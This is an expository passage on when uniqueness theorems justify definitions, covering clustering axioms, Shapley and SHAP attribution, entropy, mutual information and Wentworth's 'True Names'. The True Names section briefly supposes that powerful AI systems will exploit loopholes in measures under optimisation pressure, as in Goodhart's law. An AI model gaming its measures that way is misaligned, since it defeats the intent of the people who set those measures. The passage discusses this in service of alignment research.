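The argument for expected utility as a rule for rational choice has the same gap. Even if everyone's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows only that they ought to be representable as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, for whom drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility, but who prefers to pour it down the sink. If his other preferences also match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, he violates none of the axioms, even though he is acting against what he wants.

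Someone who holds the psychological reading therefore needs a different argument for averages. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given instead of deriving them from preferences. It tries to justify a version of the expected-value rule from dominance, the principle that an option is preferable if it turns out better in every state. Such an argument can show that Jones is making a mistake, but it doesn't supply his utilities, so we would have to learn them from something other than his choices.

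## Can reasonable axioms select a poor definition, or rule out every definition?

Lara Buchak weakened the independence axiom, but she still counts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose. The disagreement is sharper when reasonable-looking axioms lead to a definition that many people in the field avoid, or to no definition at all. Both have happened in clustering, which sorts items into groups by how close together they are. A related problem has come up in dividing credit for a result among the things that contributed to it.

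### Three conditions that no clustering method meets

A clustering method starts from the distance between every two items and returns a partition, which puts each item into exactly one group. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proposed three conditions for such a method:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
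- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: if we move items in the same group closer together and items in different groups further apart, the method returns the same partition as before.

No clustering method satisfies scale invariance, richness and consistency together. Scale invariance means that the result is the same whether we measure distances in metres or feet. Richness means that the method can produce any grouping of the points, given suitable distances. Consistency means that the grouping doesn't change when we move points in the same group closer together and points in different groups farther apart.

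The proof is short. By richness, there are distances d for which the method leaves every item in a group of its own, and other distances e for which it puts at least two items together. We can multiply e by a number so large that every distance is greater than the corresponding distance in d. By scale invariance, the method still puts the two items together. But the method separates all the items under d, so going from d to the enlarged distances only moves items in different groups further apart. By consistency, the method must then leave every item on its own, which is a contradiction.

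Excluding the partition into single items doesn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg showed that it arises whenever a method can return two partitions where one subdivides the other, such as houses grouped by street and houses grouped by village.

Variants of single linkage show that any two of the conditions are compatible. Single linkage repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness. Stopping when the two closest groups are more than, say, 100 metres apart violates only scale invariance. Stopping when they are further apart than a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data violates only consistency.

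### Scoring partitions instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the impossibility arises largely from what Kleinberg chose to axiomatise. His conditions apply to a clustering method, which returns one partition, while theirs apply to a quality measure, which scores every partition of the data. For a quality measure, consistency means that a partition's score never worsens when items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move farther apart, though the same change may improve another partition's score even more.

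One of their measures, called weakest link, is the longest hop needed to travel between members of the same group, divided by the shortest distance between members of different groups. Lower scores are better. Suppose that two houses are 50 metres apart if they are in the same street, 200 metres apart if they are in different streets of the same village, and 1,000 metres apart if they are in different villages. Grouping the houses by street scores 50/200, or 0.25, and grouping them by village scores 200/1,000, or 0.2, so grouping by village is better on this measure.

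If the houses in each street are now moved closer, to 10 metres apart, the only distances that change are within villages, and they all shrink. Any method that returned the villages must therefore still return them if it satisfies Kleinberg's version of consistency. But the villages still score 0.2, while the streets now score 0.05. It would be odd to insist on the villages after the streets have become so distinct. *Clustering Redemption* makes the same objection. When one group splits into two tight subgroups, it may be more natural to ask for one more group, but Kleinberg's condition forbids this.

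Ackerman and Ben-David also considered how to tell whether a list of axioms for clustering is a good one. Ideally, every real clustering measure would satisfy the list and everything else would violate at least one axiom, but nobody can check this without already having a definition of clustering, so they checked examples instead. Kleinberg's list does badly because for each of his conditions there is an ordinary clustering method that violates it. Their own first three axioms were too permissive. A measure that doubles its score unless two particular items share a group satisfies all three, so they added a fourth axiom requiring that the score not depend on the identity of the items.

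Many measures satisfy the four axioms, including weakest link, which suits groups that form chains, and others that suit groups clustered around a centre. The axioms therefore show that clustering can be coherent despite Kleinberg's theorem, but they don't determine which partition to prefer.

### The one method for hierarchies

Kleinberg's conflict between streets and villages also disappears if a method doesn't have to choose between them. A hierarchical method returns a partition for every distance threshold, and groups can only merge as the threshold rises. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, proved that exactly one hierarchical method satisfies these conditions:

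- If the data consist of two items at distance δ, they merge at threshold δ.
- Suppose we map one set of items into another, possibly sending several items to the same place, so that no distance grows. Then two items never merge later after the mapping than before it.
- No items merge at a threshold below the smallest distance in the data.

The one method is single linkage. At threshold r, it puts two items in the same group if a chain of items connects them with each step of length r or less.

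The first two conditions are enough to prove this. Suppose a route joins two houses, x and y, with no hop longer than r. If two neighbouring houses on the route are at distance δ, we can map a data set of two items at distance δ onto them. Those two items merge at δ, so the neighbours merge at δ or earlier. Every house on the route is therefore in the same group at threshold r.

Suppose instead that there is no such route. Then the houses we can reach from x in hops of at most r form one set, the rest, including y, form another, and every distance between the two sets is greater than r. We map each set to its own point and let the distance between the two points be the smallest gap between the sets. This map increases no distance, and the two points merge only when the threshold reaches that gap, so x and y can't have merged at r.

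Many people who use clustering think single linkage is a poor method. If a line of farmhouses 50 metres apart runs between two towns, single linkage merges the towns once it merges points 50 metres apart. Statisticians call this chaining. Carlsson and Mémoli compare a row of items, each at distance 1 from the next, with a set of equally many items that are all at distance 1 from one another. Single linkage gives the two sets identical hierarchies, even though the ends of a 100-item row are 99 apart.

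Practitioners usually prefer complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their furthest members, or average linkage, which averages the distance over all pairs. Both violate the condition about mappings. Suppose A and C are at distance 3, B and C at distance 4, and A and B at distance 5. Complete linkage merges A and C at threshold 3. If we shorten the distance from A to B to 2, A merges with B first and C joins them only at 4, so A and C merge later even though no distance has grown.

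A practitioner can accept this, because A now has a neighbour closer than C. The condition about mappings resembles the harmless idea that closer items are easier to group, but it also rules out moving an item from one group to a closer one.

Complete linkage does have a defect, because tiny changes in the data can drastically alter its output. Three items at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line all merge at threshold 1. If we move the last item slightly further out, it joins the others only at a threshold above 2. With single linkage, changing each distance by at most some amount changes each merging threshold by at most the same amount.

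Carlsson and Mémoli call it seemingly paradoxical that practitioners avoid the method with the best theoretical properties. They take the preference for other methods as evidence that a good method should take density into account, meaning how tightly packed the items are, rather than as a mistake.

Carlsson and Mémoli's companion paper, *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010), shows why their theorem couldn't select a method of that kind. It varies the mappings to which the condition applies. If the mappings may send several items to the same place, only single linkage satisfies the condition. If they may not, other methods also satisfy it, including relatives of DBSCAN, a popular density-based method. If the mappings must preserve every distance exactly, almost any rule satisfies it. The proof above maps a whole set of houses to one point, which erases all information about how crowded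 they were. Accepting the condition in its strongest form, which covers such mappings, therefore means ignoring density.

Other clustering theorems make this kind of choice explicit. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2012) relaxes one of Kleinberg's axioms, adds properties that only single linkage satisfies, and offers them as guidance about when single linkage is appropriate. *Characterizing Properties for Q-Clustering* (2012) proves one uniqueness theorem for single linkage and another for a rival method called Max-Sum. The two lists of conditions share two items and differ in the third. Neither theorem shows that its method is better, but together they identify what a user has to decide. For example, someone tracing an infection from person to person may well want the chains that single linkage produces.

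### Dividing fifty euros

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a theorem about how to divide what a group of people earn together. Suppose Anna would earn €10 alone, Bob would earn €20 alone, and together they earn €50. Shapley's rule considers every order in which people can join the group and gives each person the average of what they add. If Anna joins first, she adds €10 and Bob adds €40. If Bob joins first, he adds €20 and Anna adds €30. Anna therefore gets €20 and Bob gets €30.

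*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the group earns.
- Anonymity: the shares don't depend on people's names, so people who contribute equally get equal shares.
- Dummy: someone who adds to every group only what he or she would earn alone gets exactly that amount.
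- Linearity: if the same people run two businesses, each person's share of the combined earnings is the sum of his or her shares in the two, and if all the earnings double, so do the shares.

We can see why by splitting the earnings into three businesses. The first pays €10 whenever Anna is present, the second pays €20 whenever Bob is present, and the third pays €20 only when both are present. Together they give the original figures of 10, 20 and 50. The dummy axiom and efficiency give Anna all the earnings of the first business and Bob all the earnings of the second. Anonymity and efficiency split the earnings of the third equally between them. Linearity then gives Anna 10 + 10 and Bob 20 + 10. The same method works for any number of people, because we can always split the earnings into businesses that each pay only when certain people are all present.

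Linearity is the axiom people are most likely to question. Anna and Bob could instead divide the €50 in proportion to what they would earn alone, which gives her €16.67 and him €33.33. For two people who never make a loss, this rule satisfies the other three axioms if we also divide equally when neither would earn anything alone. Some people will find it fairer. But there is a good reason for linearity that doesn't depend on Shapley's formula. The division for a whole year shouldn't depend on whether Anna and Bob settle their accounts monthly or annually.

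### From earnings to predictions

Computer scientists have applied the theorem to machine learning. A model that predicts whether someone will repay a loan uses features such as income and age, and people want to know how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed a method called SHAP, which treats the features as the people and divides up the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. They justified it with a uniqueness theorem. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a careful version of the result. The Shapley values are the only explanation that satisfies four conditions:

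- local accuracy, which is efficiency applied to a prediction;
- missingness, under which an absent feature gets no credit;
- a restricted form of symmetry;
- a restricted form of consistency, under which a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Shapley's theorem takes as given what each group would earn. Anna can work without Bob, but a model that needs both income and age can't run without age. To find what income would contribute alone, we have to substitute something for the missing age. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common ways to do this. We can draw the missing features at random from the data, from cases that match the features we know, or from a causal model of how the known features affect the others.

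This choice can decide the result. Suppose two features are always equal to each other, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model uses only feature 1 and outputs its value, so the average prediction is 0.5. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

| | Missing features drawn at random | Missing features drawn from matching cases |
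|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only feature 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Only feature 2 known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to feature 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two games differ only when we know just feature 2. Feature 2 gives no information about the output if we draw feature 1 at random, but it determines the output if we draw feature 1 from cases that match feature 2, because the two features are always equal. In the second game, feature 2 gets half the credit, although the model never uses it. Each column shows the only division of credit that satisfies Shapley's axioms for its game, but his theorem doesn't determine which game to use. We must therefore choose a whole rule for filling in missing features, which is a much larger choice than the single number q that distinguishes the Rényi and Tsallis entropies from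 Shannon's.

Drawing at random gives credit only to features the model reads, but it also feeds the model impossible cases, such as a 0 for feature 1 with a 1 for feature 2. Suppose another model outputs three times feature 1 minus twice feature 2. It gives the same output as our model in every case that can occur, but random draws give feature 1 a credit of 1.5 and feature 2 a credit of −1, because the calculation depends on how the model treats cases that never occur. Drawing from matching cases gives each feature a credit of 0.25 for either model.

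One calculation describes the formula inside the model, and the other describes what a feature reveals about the output. An auditor who suspects that a lender uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity might well want ethnicity to get credit even if it is not an input to the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that this variety of games makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any one method. They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with their values in a fixed reference case and has its own uniqueness theorem. In our example, a reference case of two zeros gives feature 1 a credit of 1 and feature 2 none, while a reference case of two ones gives neither feature any credit because there is no difference to explain. Baseline Shapley makes the arbitrary choice easier to see, but someone still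 has to choose the reference case.

Shapley explanations also depend on which of a model's outputs is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the same model's probabilities, log odds, and yes-or-no decisions. The explanations sometimes differed on which feature was most important and on whether a feature's contribution was positive or negative.

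### Credit that can't predict what the model does

Even if someone fixes all these choices by convention, the feature credits may not answer the practical questions many people use them for, such as whether a higher income would have helped a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that resemble Shapley's axioms. In a complete method, the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a comparison group. In a linear method, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on the way from a reference case to the actual one.

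The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose three lending models use only income, and each gives an applicant who earns €40,000 a 0.5 probability of approval. In the comparison group, half the people earn €20,000 and half earn €80,000. Each model's approval probability is linear between these incomes.

| Chance of approval at | €20,000 | €40,000 | €80,000 | Credit to income | Would a small rise help? |
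|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | yes |
| Model B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.2 | yes |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | no |

With one feature, completeness requires the credit to be 0.5 minus the group's average. Income gets the same credit under models B and C, although raising it would have opposite effects. Raising income would help under both A and B, but its credits there have opposite signs.

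Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result. If the models can take enough different shapes, and the comparison group includes some cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood, then for any behaviour near the applicant and any credit, some model has that behaviour and yields that credit. Someone who sees only the credit therefore can't reliably say whether a rise would help. Her chance of being right about the worst-case model for which it helps, plus her chance of being right about the worst-case model for which it doesn't, is at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

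This claim is about the worst case, and real models might be better behaved, so the paper also studies a very simple family of models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. For suitable comparison groups, the sign of the credit does not match the sign of the local slope between a quarter and a half of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular data sets, on subjects such as wine, credit and chess, and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks to similar accuracy and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the credit assigned to a feature could predict both whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

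SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data. None of the methods beat guessing on images, so that failure isn't specific to methods that satisfy the axioms.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that a credit isn't a prediction about small changes. In model A, the −0.2 correctly shows that the applicant does worse than the comparison group, which may be what she wants to know. This is a good defence of the number but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Suppose two such rules each improve a result by 10 when used alone but have no effect together. Each rule adds 10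 if it comes first and takes away 10 if it comes second, so each gets an average credit of zero.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) raises a different objection, that the theorem shows only that simple summaries can't capture complicated models. This is a fair objection to the main theorem, but less so to the result about axⁿ − x. The paper claims that credits for single features fail even for extremely simple models if the data contain one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. This works well in our example with two equal features. Together they get a credit of 0.5, whether we draw missing features at random or from matching cases, and whichever of the two models we explain.

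Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing any of ten features by 5% could change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 test runs would detect more than 90% of the models that are this sensitive, with no false alarms.

Bilodeau and colleagues attribute part of the failure to efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the total. Their results also raise doubts about whether efficiency should be an axiom. Anna and Bob's shares must add up to €50 because they have €50 to divide, but a prediction doesn't have to be divided.

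More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) showed that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking reflects the model in question, and a stable ranking is the same for equally good models. Complete here means that the ranking always puts one of any two features above the other. A computer has checked the four-line proof. In our example, a model that reads only feature 1 is exactly as accurate as one that reads only feature 2. A faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't place the two features level.

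The two versions of SHAP fail to satisfy different parts of this list. With random draws, the credits reflect which features each model uses, but the features' ranking reverses if retraining produces the other model. With draws from matching cases, the two features always tie, even when the model ignores one of them. For models built from many small decision trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives an idealised formula for the ratio of credit between two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives one feature about 5.3 times as much credit as the other, but it needs adjusting to match experiments.

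## When is a uniqueness theorem evidence that a definition is the right one?

A valid uniqueness proof is not enough to make a definition the right one, though it may still be evidence. Shapley's theorem is as sound as Shannon's, but an engineer can use entropy to work out how far a file can be compressed, while a loan applicant can't learn from Shapley feature credits whether a higher income would help.

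### The case for

A uniqueness theorem rules out rival definitions that satisfy the same axioms. *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, imagines that in the early twentieth century we want to measure how much one quantity tells us about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reveals about an engine's temperature. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, which describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The square is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for quantities on an exact line, which seems reasonable, but the same is true of countless other formulas. Once there is a uniqueness theorem, anyone who prefers another formula has to say which axiom they reject. If Anna and Bob disagree about how to divide their €50, Shapley's theorem lets them argue about linearity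 instead, which they may find easier to settle.

A uniqueness theorem is stronger evidence when separately chosen conditions lead to the same definition. Shannon's conditions on uncertainty, the shortest codes for long messages, and the number of ways to arrange dice all lead to the same formula. *Foundations of Inference* (Knuth and Skilling, 2018) adds another route, starting from statements joined with "or". It assumes that a joined statement gets a larger number than its parts, that joining the same statement to two others keeps them in order, and that the grouping of the joins makes no difference. On a suitable scale, the numbers must then add. Similar assumptions about independent systems, such as the suit of a card and a musical key, make the numbers multiply. Knuth and Skilling then show that a quantity whose optimum agrees with this multiplication must have the form p log p, which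 yields entropy. These routes would be unlikely to agree if the concept were arbitrary.

The agreement between these routes to entropy is less surprising because they share a step. In each, a quantity multiplies when independent things combine, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. The agreement may therefore show mainly that entropy is the natural measure where independence matters in this way.

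### The case against

Anyone can choose a formula first and then find axioms that single it out, so every formula has a worthless uniqueness theorem, like the one whose only axiom restated the draper's rule. Knuth and Skilling say axioms should be convincing for the application and so compelling that denying them "would be intolerable". Few axioms in this report meet that standard. Users of Tsallis entropy reject Shannon's chain rule, and many people who make the Allais choices reject independence without discomfort.

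Shannon entropy's rivals also have uniqueness theorems. Beck (2009), in *Generalized information and entropy measures in physics*, reviews several of these rivals, including the Rényi, Tsallis, Abe, Kaniadakis and Sharma–Mittal entropies. *An overview of generalized entropic forms* (2021) sorts most of the known entropies into three families, each with two adjustable numbers, and gives many of them axioms modelled on Shannon and Khinchin's. Different lists of axioms can also lead to the same formula. Ilić and Stanković (2013), in *An axiomatic characterization of generalized entropies under analyticity condition*, reach the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, and a third called Nath's, by assuming that entropy depends very smoothly on the number of outcomes instead of assuming maximality or expandability. Csiszár (2008) surveys many theorems of this kind in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information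 Measures*.

Finally, a uniqueness theorem assumes what type of object the definition should be. Shannon, for example, assumed that uncertainty depends only on probabilities. Suppose a friend picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. Learning whether it is even gives us one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. But if we have to guess the number, the smallest expected squared error is 8.25 with no hint, 8 if we know whether the number is even, and 2 if we know whether it is above 5. No function of the probabilities alone can distinguish the two hints, whatever axioms we put on it. Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, discusses measures that depend on the subject matter as well as the probabilities.

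### How far a theorem should move us

We can combine these arguments using Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that before hearing of any theorem we think 30% of proposed definitions are right, and that every right definition has a uniqueness theorem.

| Share of wrong definitions that also have a theorem | Right ones with a theorem, out of 1,000 proposals | Wrong ones with a theorem | Chance that a definition with a theorem is right |
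|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Half | 300 | 350 | 46% |
| One in ten | 300 | 70 | 81% |

If any uniqueness theorem counts as evidence, the top row applies, because every formula has a trivial one. The lower rows require a theorem that would be hard to obtain for a wrong definition, so the quality of the axioms matters more than the existence of a proof.

A second theorem adds evidence only if it is independent of the first. If half of wrong definitions have each theorem, and having one makes the other no more likely, then having both raises the chance that the definition is right from 46% to 63% (300 in 475). If the proof of the second theorem relies on the first, the chance stays at 46%. Baez and colleagues' theorem about information loss is an example of this dependence, because its proof uses Faddeev's theorem.

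The result also depends on how likely the definition was to be right before the theorem was considered, and people disagree about that. *Agent foundations*, a post by the researcher Alex Altair, compares the mathematical study of agents with the theory of computation, which Alan Turing founded largely by thinking rather than experimenting. One commenter objected that we remember the few elegant definitions that proved useful and forget the many that didn't, and that computation may be a one-off. Another replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed successes that came from thought, including information theory and several of Galileo's concepts. If the first commenter is right and only 5% of proposed definitions are right to begin with, a theorem that one in ten wrong definitions could also satisfy raises the chance to just 34%.

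### Four tests

The arguments on both sides suggest four tests for a particular theorem:

- Did people have reasons for the axioms apart from the formula? If they didn't, the theorem only repeats the formula.
- How far does the answer move when we weaken one axiom? People rarely have a reason for an axiom in its exact form, so a large change means that the result depends on a detail nobody can defend.
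- Does the definition have an independent operational meaning, as entropy does in coding?
- Is the remaining choice harmless for the intended use?

| | Reasons for the axioms | Effect of weakening one | Operational meaning | Remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Good, except for the exact weights in the chain rule | Rényi and Tsallis families, each with one adjustable number | Shortest average code length | A unit, which is harmless |
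| Kolmogorov complexity | No axioms, but separate definitions of the prefix version agree | Without the prefix condition, a gap that grows slowly with length | Length of the shortest program | A bounded difference, harmless for long strings but not for an agent's prior |
| Utility | Good, though many people reject independence | A whole extra function for attitude to risk | None, only a gamble that is equally good | Zero and unit, harmless for one person's choices but not for comparing people |
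| Shapley value | Good for shared earnings, weak for predictions | Other divisions, such as €16.67 for Anna instead of €20 | None for predictions | None for earnings, but for predictions a rule for missing features that can decide the answer |
| Single linkage | Good at first sight, but one condition rules out density | Relatives of DBSCAN also qualify | Smallest possible longest hop between two items | None |

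Entropy does best on these tests. The weak point of its uniqueness theorem is the choice of weights in the chain rule, but the source coding theorem arrives at p log p without those weights. Kolmogorov complexity and utility show that the last test can't be answered until someone states what the definition will be used for. The Shapley value does well for dividing earnings and badly for explaining predictions, although the same uniqueness theorem applies to both.

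Single linkage has respectable axioms, an exact task and no remaining choice, yet most practitioners still avoid it. The most likely explanation is that it captures a natural concept, reachability through a chain of short hops, that differs from what people mean by a cluster. A theorem can help to show that a concept is natural, but the four tests don't check whether it is the concept someone intended.

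### True Names

Wentworth proposed a test in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which explains why some alignment researchers work on definitions. He starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In his story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel. Optimisation pressure is the strength of a search for whatever scores highest, including through loopholes, and Wentworth expects powerful AI systems to apply a great deal of it.

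He calls a mathematical formulation a True Name if it keeps working under that pressure. His example of a formulation that fails involves a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The designers make sure the leak has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, but an adversary still recovers information from fourth-order statistics, which involve averages of products of four values.

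Two quantities can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Suppose the current in a wire is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the radio signal is its square. Their correlation is zero because a strong signal accompanies positive and negative currents equally often, but you can still tell from the signal when the wire is idle.

Wentworth's remedy is to require zero mutual information. Mutual information is the average reduction in one quantity's entropy when we learn another, and for the wire it is 0.918 bits. According to a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, it can be zero only if the quantities are independent. The definition needs an average because a single observation can make us less certain, although observations never do so on average. In the lecture's example, we have 0.59 bits of uncertainty about rain before looking outside. If we then see clouds, and it rains on half of cloudy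 days, our uncertainty rises to one bit. If a leak has zero mutual information with the secrets, no analysis of that leak can reveal anything about them.

Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties we intuitively expect of the concept but did not build into the definition. A uniqueness theorem works in the opposite direction, deriving a formula from expected properties. *Math That Clicks*, another post about choosing definitions, says less formally that "the concept should jump out of the math".

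Mutual information has many of the properties we expect of a measure of dependence. It is zero only for independent quantities, processing a signal can't increase it, and Shannon proved that its maximum for a noisy channel is the fastest rate at which anyone can send messages through the channel almost without error. Single linkage doesn't cluster as we expect, because it merges two towns connected by a line of farmhouses. Feature credits that satisfy Shapley-like axioms also fail to meet expectations, because they don't reliably predict what a small change in a feature would do.

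The mathematician Scott Garrabrant mostly agreed with Wentworth but thought robustness was a consequence of having a True Name, not the definition of one. He compared it to inertia, which makes a body hard to push, although "hard to push" doesn't explain what inertia is. Wentworth accepted this but suggested that robustness might be a sufficient condition for having a True Name. The distinction matters in practice because someone who knows only that a good formula withstands pressure can reject a bad one after it breaks, but has little help in finding a good one.

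### Two signals and a hash

Mutual information has drawn two serious objections. Suppose a device generates a random one-bit key and a second random bit. Its electricity use reveals the second bit, and its radio signal reveals only whether the two bits differ (their "exclusive or", or XOR). Neither measurement alone reveals anything about the key, but an adversary who has both knows the key exactly.

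The formula still works if we apply it to the key and all the signals together, which share one full bit of information. But the designers then need a complete list of the signals an adversary could observe, and they may not have thought of the device's vibrations. Zero mutual information protects them against any use of the signals on their list, but not against a signal they left out.

The other objection is that mutual information counts links that nobody can find in practice. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. If someone hashes a secret number and then the next number up, the two strings share a great deal of information, but an observer who doesn't know the number cannot feasibly connect them. Public-key encryption relies on the same difficulty. The encrypted message and the public key together determine the original message, so by Shannon's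 measure the system leaks everything, although no known method could recover the message in a reasonable time.

This error is safe for the radio's designers. If they test devices with mutual information, they may reject a secure one, but they won't accept a leaky one as long as their list of signals is complete. The error would be dangerous for someone who wanted to make sure that information did get through. An auditor who required a company's report to share as much information as possible with its accounts could receive the accounts in encrypted form. The formula therefore works as a True Name for "nothing leaks" but not for "the reader learns something".

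A finite sample can't establish that two variables have exactly zero mutual information. If two independent fair coins are each tossed three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the estimate from those tosses is 0.918 bits. But a small error in a measure does limited harm. If a leak about a fair coin toss carries at most 0.0001 bits, an adversary can guess the toss correctly at most 50.6% of the time. More generally, if a measure is always within 0.01 of the true value, the option that scores highest on it is within 0.02 of the best. Goodhart's law is mainly a danger when a measure that was close in familiar cases is far off in unfamiliar ones.

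### Natural definitions in mathematics

Correlation and mutual information agree in familiar cases. If two signals have a joint normal distribution, zero correlation implies zero mutual information, so a designer who only met such signals could use either definition. Mathematicians often have to choose between definitions like these, and *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, by the philosopher Jamie Tappenden, studies how they do it.

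His simplest example is the prime numbers. Schools define a prime as a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Another definition is that a prime divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. The number 6 fails this test, since it divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. The two definitions pick out the same whole numbers, but they differ for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole. There, apart from sign, only 1 and 2 divide 2. But 2 divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), without dividing either factor. Number theorists kept the word "prime" for the second property because it explains the most important facts about primes, a choice they could not have based on theorems about whole numbers alone.

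Tappenden's main example looks much more artificial. A number is a square modulo 7 if it leaves the same remainder on division by 7 as some perfect square. In Quanta Magazine's example, 11 is a square modulo 7 because it leaves the remainder 4, but 7 is not a square modulo 11. For most pairs of odd primes, either both are squares modulo each other or neither is. The exceptions are pairs like 7 and 11, where both primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved this law, called quadratic reciprocity, in several ways.

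The Legendre symbol (n/p) is 1 if n is a square modulo the odd prime p, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if p divides n. It seems a mere trick for packing three cases into one sign. It does shorten the law to one line:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For the primes 7 and 11, the exponent in the law of quadratic reciprocity is 6 × 10/4 = 15, so the product of the two Legendre symbols is −1, which is correct. But brevity alone doesn't make a definition natural, since someone could also invent a word that covers both milkshakes and Saturn.

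The evidence that the Legendre symbol is a natural definition came from later mathematics. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, and Dirichlet used the symbol to reduce the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two. Others looked for similar laws for cubes and higher powers, and after nearly two centuries the search led to Artin's reciprocity law, which depends on a more general function. For squares, that function is the Legendre symbol. Tappenden concludes that the symbol is natural, and that whether a definition is natural is a mathematical question with a substantial answer.

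That conclusion didn't require a uniqueness theorem. The evidence was that a definition made for one purpose kept turning up in work with other purposes, much as p log p turned up in coding and in physics. This evidence is hard to fake, because nobody could have chosen the Legendre symbol to suit a theory that didn't yet exist. But it can take generations to appear, so it is little help to someone choosing between new definitions now.

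### Why operational definitions may deserve more trust

Some researchers trust a definition more if it measures performance in a task than if it follows from axioms. Shannon leaned toward this view. One reason is that we know what such a definition measures, whether or not we accept any axioms.

Another reason is that the same axioms can take many logically equivalent forms, and loosening different forms can give different definitions. We can loosen Shannon's chain rule towards Tsallis's entropy or towards Rényi's, and we can't tell from the original rule which change is more faithful to it.

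The XOR example has led researchers to try to divide the information that two signals give about a third quantity into what only one signal gives, what both give, and what only the two together give. They have proposed many measures, each with its own axioms, and haven't agreed on one.

Operational definitions also have rivals, because different tasks can lead to different definitions. Suppose that the cost of storing a string doubles with every extra digit. In 1965 L. L. Campbell proved a coding theorem for costs of this type, which uses Rényi entropy instead of Shannon entropy. For doubling costs, the order of the Rényi entropy is 1/2. For letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the limit on this way of counting is 1.519 digits per letter, compared with 1.459 for Shannon entropy.

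But an engineer can find out whether her costs double with each digit, whereas hardly anyone could say directly whether the weights in a chain rule should be p or the square root of p. By naming a task, we can replace a dispute about axioms with a question about the situation. If nobody can name one, we may have only the axioms to argue about.

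## Is there a uniqueness theorem for concepts that humans and AI systems share?

The closest thing to a uniqueness theorem in AI alignment starts from the task of translating between two minds. Translation can be hard even if the minds predict exactly the same observations. Suppose Anna explains pupils' exam marks by two hidden abilities, verbal and spatial. Bob explains the same marks by general ability, which is the sum of Anna's two, and by a leaning towards words, which is verbal minus spatial ability. Their predictions never differ, but no single variable in Bob's model corresponds to Anna's "verbal ability".

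Bob can at least calculate verbal ability from his two quantities. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats factor analysis, the statistical method behind models like these, as a minimal neural network and studies a harder problem with it. Even if we know how many hidden factors there are and have chosen between descriptions like Anna's and Bob's, the data still don't fully determine the factors.

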